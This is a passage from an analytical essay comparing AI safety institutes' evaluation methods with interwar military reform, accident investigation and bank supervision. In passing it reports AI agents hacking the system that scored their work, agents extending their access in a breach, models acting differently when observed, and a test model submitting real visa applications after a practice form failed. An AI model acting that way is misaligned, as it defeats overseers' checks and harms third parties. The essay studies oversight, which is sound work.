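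| RAF's reporting system for radar | Daventry demonstration, February 1935 | Filter room, after the 1938 exercises | 3 years or more |
| German combined-arms manual | Seeckt's order, December 1919 | First part, 1921 | Nearly 2 years |
| AISI's view of computing budgets | New models, from November 2025 | Published warning, March 2026 | About 4 months |
| AISI's rules on internet access | Incident, 28 July 2026 | Most tests resumed, 1 October 2026 | 9 weeks |

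AISI works much faster than the interwar forces did, but its subject also changes much faster. It published results for GPT-6 Astra on 28 September 2026, and by 2 December, about nine weeks later, a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into AISI's hardest simulated network. The top speed of a fighter roughly doubled between 1925 and 1940, whereas the length of hacking task that leading models could manage doubled every 4.7 months, by AISI's earlier estimate. At that rate, it grows by about a third in nine weeks and almost sixfold in a year, so even a nine-week revision, though quick for a government body, is slow compared with the models' progress.

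A test can also become too easy for new models before anyone has a replacement. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) concerns a case from that February, in which Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated most of Anthropic's autonomy tests. The company's finding about automated research therefore rested mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff.

This difference weakens Rosen's explanation most. A junior naval aviator in 1925 could hope to command a carrier by the early 1940s, and the ship would still be familiar to him. If a tester takes even five years to reach a senior post, the tests she specialised in will no longer distinguish between models by then. Institutes can hire senior specialists from outside, as AISI did, but Rosen described a different mechanism.

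The case for trials is stronger for AISI than it was for interwar forces. The US Navy could hold only one large Fleet Problem a year, and it had to keep the *Ranger* once it had built the ship. AISI can rerun most automated tests within days and easily drop a bad one. It also has less excuse than the French army for basing its methods on sunk costs, since it has not built anything like France's fortifications.

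Modern armed forces face the same acceleration. Kreps (2025), in *AI on the Frontline*, writes that the time between a technology becoming available and its incorporation into doctrine has shrunk from years to months. Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that uses AI to identify objects in video, went from training its algorithms to live use in under a year. The interwar record may therefore be nearly as difficult to apply to today's armed forces as to safety institutes.

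Companies could give testers more time by slowing down. Anthropic's chief executive proposes this in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) because he thinks AI has advanced drastically faster since the summer, mostly by helping to build its successors. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. If he is right, an institute needs both time and models strong enough to learn from. The interwar services had time and weapons to study, since most of the new weapons had already appeared in early form by 1918.

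### The model as opponent

An AI model takes part in its own evaluation and may behave differently if it recognises the test. Amodei notes that in the Hugging Face incident, agents tried to hack into the system that scored their work. Japanese listeners could follow a Fleet Problem by radio, but they could not change how American aircraft performed in it.

The interwar trials are still a fair guide to measuring ability, because a model usually tries to complete the task, much as a bomber crew tries to hit the ship. They don't help testers predict how a model will tend to behave in ordinary use, because a model may act differently when it is observed. The 1921 bombing trials did not have this problem, since being watched could not affect whether the *Ostfriesland* sank.

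Some writers would object to calling the model an opponent. Singh (2026) complains in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them*, much as Melanie Mitchell does, that talk of "going rogue" hides OpenAI's responsibility for the conditions behind the breach. He and Samir Passi use the term "delegated discretion" for an agent's freedom to decide how to pursue its assignment, and he thinks OpenAI's agents had enough of it to extend their access. On this view, the agents resemble badly supervised subordinates. Amodei's description of the same agents as having acted like a "fanatically devoted collective" sounds much more like a description of an enemy.

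For now, Singh's description seems more useful for preventing further incidents, because tighter permissions and a closed connection would have stopped most of the known ones. It will become less useful if models get better at working around such limits. The Naval War College's practice of having someone play the opponent would then matter more, though that person would have to imagine a mind much less familiar than a Japanese admiral's.

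### Final judgement

By 1945 the war had settled many arguments about the doctrines of 1939. An air offensive had tested British fighter control, and an invasion had tested French command methods. Officers who had been badly wrong in 1939 usually found out, although the war ranked doctrines only roughly. Overy points out that the German lead in combining aircraft and tanks was brief, because by the end of the war the Allies had adopted the same approach with far more of both. He also thinks it is too early to judge from the wars in Ukraine and Gaza whether precision warfare works.

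A safety institute may never find out whether its tests work. If a year passes without a disaster, the tests may have caught the dangerous models, no model may have been dangerous, or the people who could have misused one may not have tried. Separating these explanations would require knowing what would have happened that year with different tests, or with none. Successful tests make this harder, because if a developer holds back a model after a worrying result, nobody sees what the model would have done.

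A year without an AI disaster is weak evidence that an institute's tests are good. Suppose, hypothetically, that the yearly chance of a disaster is 1 per cent with good tests and 5 per cent with poor ones. A minister who starts out 50 per cent confident that the tests are good should be 51 per cent confident after one year without a disaster and 60 per cent confident after ten. Reaching 95 per cent would take more than seventy such years, with no change to the models or the tests. A single disaster should cut the minister's confidence from 50 per cent to 17.

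An AI disaster would also be a poor test of institutes' evaluation methods. The war tested many doctrines against one another within a few years, whereas an AI accident would probably involve one developer and a few models, and would provide little evidence about other institutes' methods. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) cites normal accident theory, which holds that severe failures are inevitable over time in complex systems, and adds that audits before release may not prevent all of them. If so, one accident would not prove that an institute had tested badly.

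Near misses can supply some of the missing evidence. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes one that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026. A model Anthropic was testing was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, none of which the department processed. Testers can learn from such an episode without anyone being hurt, if somebody notices it.

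Even with very good access, evaluators may not be able to tell what the evidence shows. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence it saw at Anthropic in October had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to put it together.

Safety institutes have no equivalent of a war to test their practice conclusively, which weakens any claim that one institute's practice is better than another's. Kuo's argument about harmful reforms is also harder to apply to institutes, because he could look for the damage in the Desert War. The lack of a conclusive test matters less for explanations of why organisations change, because the interwar evidence can support them whether or not a change was wise.

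### Accident investigators and bank supervisors

A navy fights with its own ships, whereas AISI advises on other organizations' models, so a profession that inspects other people's work might be a closer match than any armed force.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has similarly little power. It investigates crashes and recommends changes but cannot make rules, according to Aerocorner's *What Is the NTSB?* Several proposals would bring its methods to AI. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends an investigative board to find the root causes of significant AI incidents. A guide described by StateScoop takes the NTSB's public reports as a model and presents investigation as a way for American states to learn continuously instead of reacting to each failure.

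The present rules fall well short of this. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara, notes that Californian officials did not think the Hugging Face attack met the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI did notify the European authorities, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation. Kara wants developers to report near misses, including those in training and testing, and to preserve the data investigators need. He also suggests trying out legal protection for companies that report early and candidly, which would reduce the risk that candour exposes them to lawsuits.

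Governments have started to move in this direction. Hoefer reports that in October the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told developers to disclose incidents immediately and put Emil Michael, a Pentagon official, in charge of designing the process.

Accident investigators have far more cases to study than AI testers do, an advantage the testers cannot copy. Aerocorner puts the NTSB's total at roughly 153,000 American aviation cases. AI testers have a few well-documented cases, mostly from one summer, and many of the models involved already have successors. Institutes also have to choose their tests before anything goes wrong, whereas investigators begin afterward.

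Bank supervision fits the timing better, since supervisors examine a bank while it is still open. The idea of applying it to AI predates Amodei's essay, as *From Principles to Rules* (2024) had already suggested that some regulators might work permanently in developers' offices. But the comparison fails on enforcement powers. 凤凰网's *Anthropic提议引入"银行式监管"，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026), a Chinese account of a CNBC report, quotes Julie Andersen Hill, a banking law specialist and dean of the University of Wyoming's law school. She explains that American supervisors can order a bank to stop an activity, limit its growth, force out managers and even close it. She thinks evaluators look a lot like an internal compliance department if the AI company picks them, controls what they see and can ignore their conclusions.

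Gyges makes a similar objection by comparing evaluators to accountants. An accountant who had dated or lived with the people she was auditing would normally have a conflict of interest, and he suspects that METR would have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic if the same rule applied. Embedded evaluators do not yet have such rules. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards for what evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to pay them. Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Accenture's expertise may be useful, but the arrangement hardly answers Hill's objection.

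Other proposals also draw on financial regulation. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body resembling the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves under government oversight. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing such a body in September, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). The proposed FRONTIER Act, which OpenAI supports, would make independent verification mandatory. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) draws on the rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis, when regulators added capital buffers and stress tests to guard against many banks failing together. It suggests that risks inside AI developers could build up in a similarly connected way.

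Tarullo (2026), a former Federal Reserve governor, observes that virtually everyone, including the banking agencies, put much of the blame for three very large American bank failures on supervision. Supervision is also slow. The Systemic Risk Centre (2025) describes examinations that can take teams of up to a dozen people six to twelve weeks. A twelve-week examination of GPT-6 Astra that began on 28 September would end on 21 December, after its successor was already in use. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered the most capable internal models of four developers in a four-week window, although it assessed a much narrower set of risks than a bank examiner does.

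Bank supervision is probably a better guide than the interwar military to questions about access, legal powers and independence, and accident investigation is a better guide to what to do after an incident. Neither helps much with how an organisation should revise its own methods before a failure shows what is wrong. The main reforms in the macro-prudential paper came after 2008, and an accident board begins work only after an accident. The interwar services had to change in peacetime, while their rivals were also changing and their own officers disagreed about the evidence. Company safety teams are in much the same position. They work inside organisations that compete directly, and their chief executives can overrule them, so the military comparison suits them better than it suits AISI.

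### Frieser and the planned blitzkrieg

The interwar evidence has problems of its own. Posen's theory rests on three countries, as Griffin notes, and all three fought in the same war. The fall of France, a single six-week campaign, counts as a success for German doctrine, a failure for French doctrine and a shock for the US Army, so anything unusual about it affects all three conclusions. The selection of cases also favours reforms that worked.

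Historians also keep revising their accounts of the campaign. Frieser (2013), in *The Blitzkrieg Legend*, rejects the familiar account that Germany spent the 1930s preparing a doctrine of blitzkrieg, or "lightning war", in which massed tanks and aircraft would defeat an enemy within weeks. The book, first published in 1995 as the official German history of the 1940 campaign, argues that both sides had solid armies and sound plans, and that Germany's victory was not inevitable.

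A HistoryNet review of the book explains that most German staff officers expected another long war of attrition and thought their country far less ready than it had been in 1914. The speed of the victory shocked them as much as it shocked the Allies. Only ten of the army's 157 divisions were panzer divisions. The Germans first planned to send the main attack through Belgium and settled on the thrust through the Ardennes only in February 1940. After crossing the Meuse, Guderian and other commanders drove for the Channel faster than their superiors wanted.

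Quarterly Review quotes the preface to Frieser's second edition, in which Günter Roth calls the planned blitzkrieg "a myth". The essay also observes that a long war favoured Germany's enemies, who had more industry. Germany therefore needed a quick victory, but that does not mean it had a doctrine for achieving one.

Dennis Showalter gives doctrine more credit in a later HistoryNet article on the campaign. He attributes the victory to technology, doctrine and execution together, and stresses that the Germans kept acting and adjusting while the French were still working out what had happened. The two views are compatible. Since the 1920s, German manuals had taught junior leaders to use their own judgement and the different arms to fight together. This settled doctrine helped the tank commanders exploit their luck, but the plan to defeat France in a single armoured stroke was new, disputed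 and partly improvised.

On Frieser's account, Germany had no blitzkrieg doctrine to adopt before its victory in 1940. This makes it much less reasonable to treat that victory as proof that Germany had chosen the right theory of war and France the wrong one. It also makes part of Posen's German case doubtful, because he set out to explain why Germany adopted blitzkrieg. It is still reasonable to say that German tanks worked better with other arms than British or French tanks did, and that the habit went back to Seeckt. The lesson for an institute is probably the modest one of training different specialists together, and it should be suspicious of any advice to rely entirely on a bold new kind of test.

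The US Navy's success with carriers also owed something to luck. Daniels writes that Pearl Harbor arguably forced the Navy to rely on carriers by putting so many battleships out of action, and that risky Japanese ship designs and tactics helped the Americans at Midway.

### How well each mechanism transfers

The ratings below are inferences from these differences. Griffin warns his own field against rushing to use theories just because they seem to apply, and that warning applies more strongly to a comparison between fields. A poor rating means the mechanism fits AI testing badly, even if it was important between the wars.

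| Mechanism | Transfers | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Mavericks | Partly | Dissenters still supply inside knowledge, but they can join another company or evaluator within weeks, while an officer had only one navy to reform. |
| Patrons and career paths | Partly for patrons, poorly for careers | A senior protector can help at once. Promotion takes longer than several generations of models, and institute posts carry no power over releases. |
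| Wargames and exercises | Partly | They can expose problems cheaply, but nobody knows how to play a future model convincingly. |
| Trials of what a model can do | Well | Testers can repeat them quickly, vary one condition at a time and correct the method. |
| Trials of how a model will behave | Poorly | The model may respond to the test, which no ship or tank did. |
| Outside authority | Partly | Ministers can direct an institute much as they directed a service, but in Britain neither can compel a developer. |
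| External shocks | Partly | They still discredit bad practice and free staff time. They reveal one fault at a time and do not rank different practices as a war did. |
| Strained resources | Well | Ambitious promises and short budgets tempt managers to drop old methods in any organisation, and testers can rerun many old tests to look for losses. |
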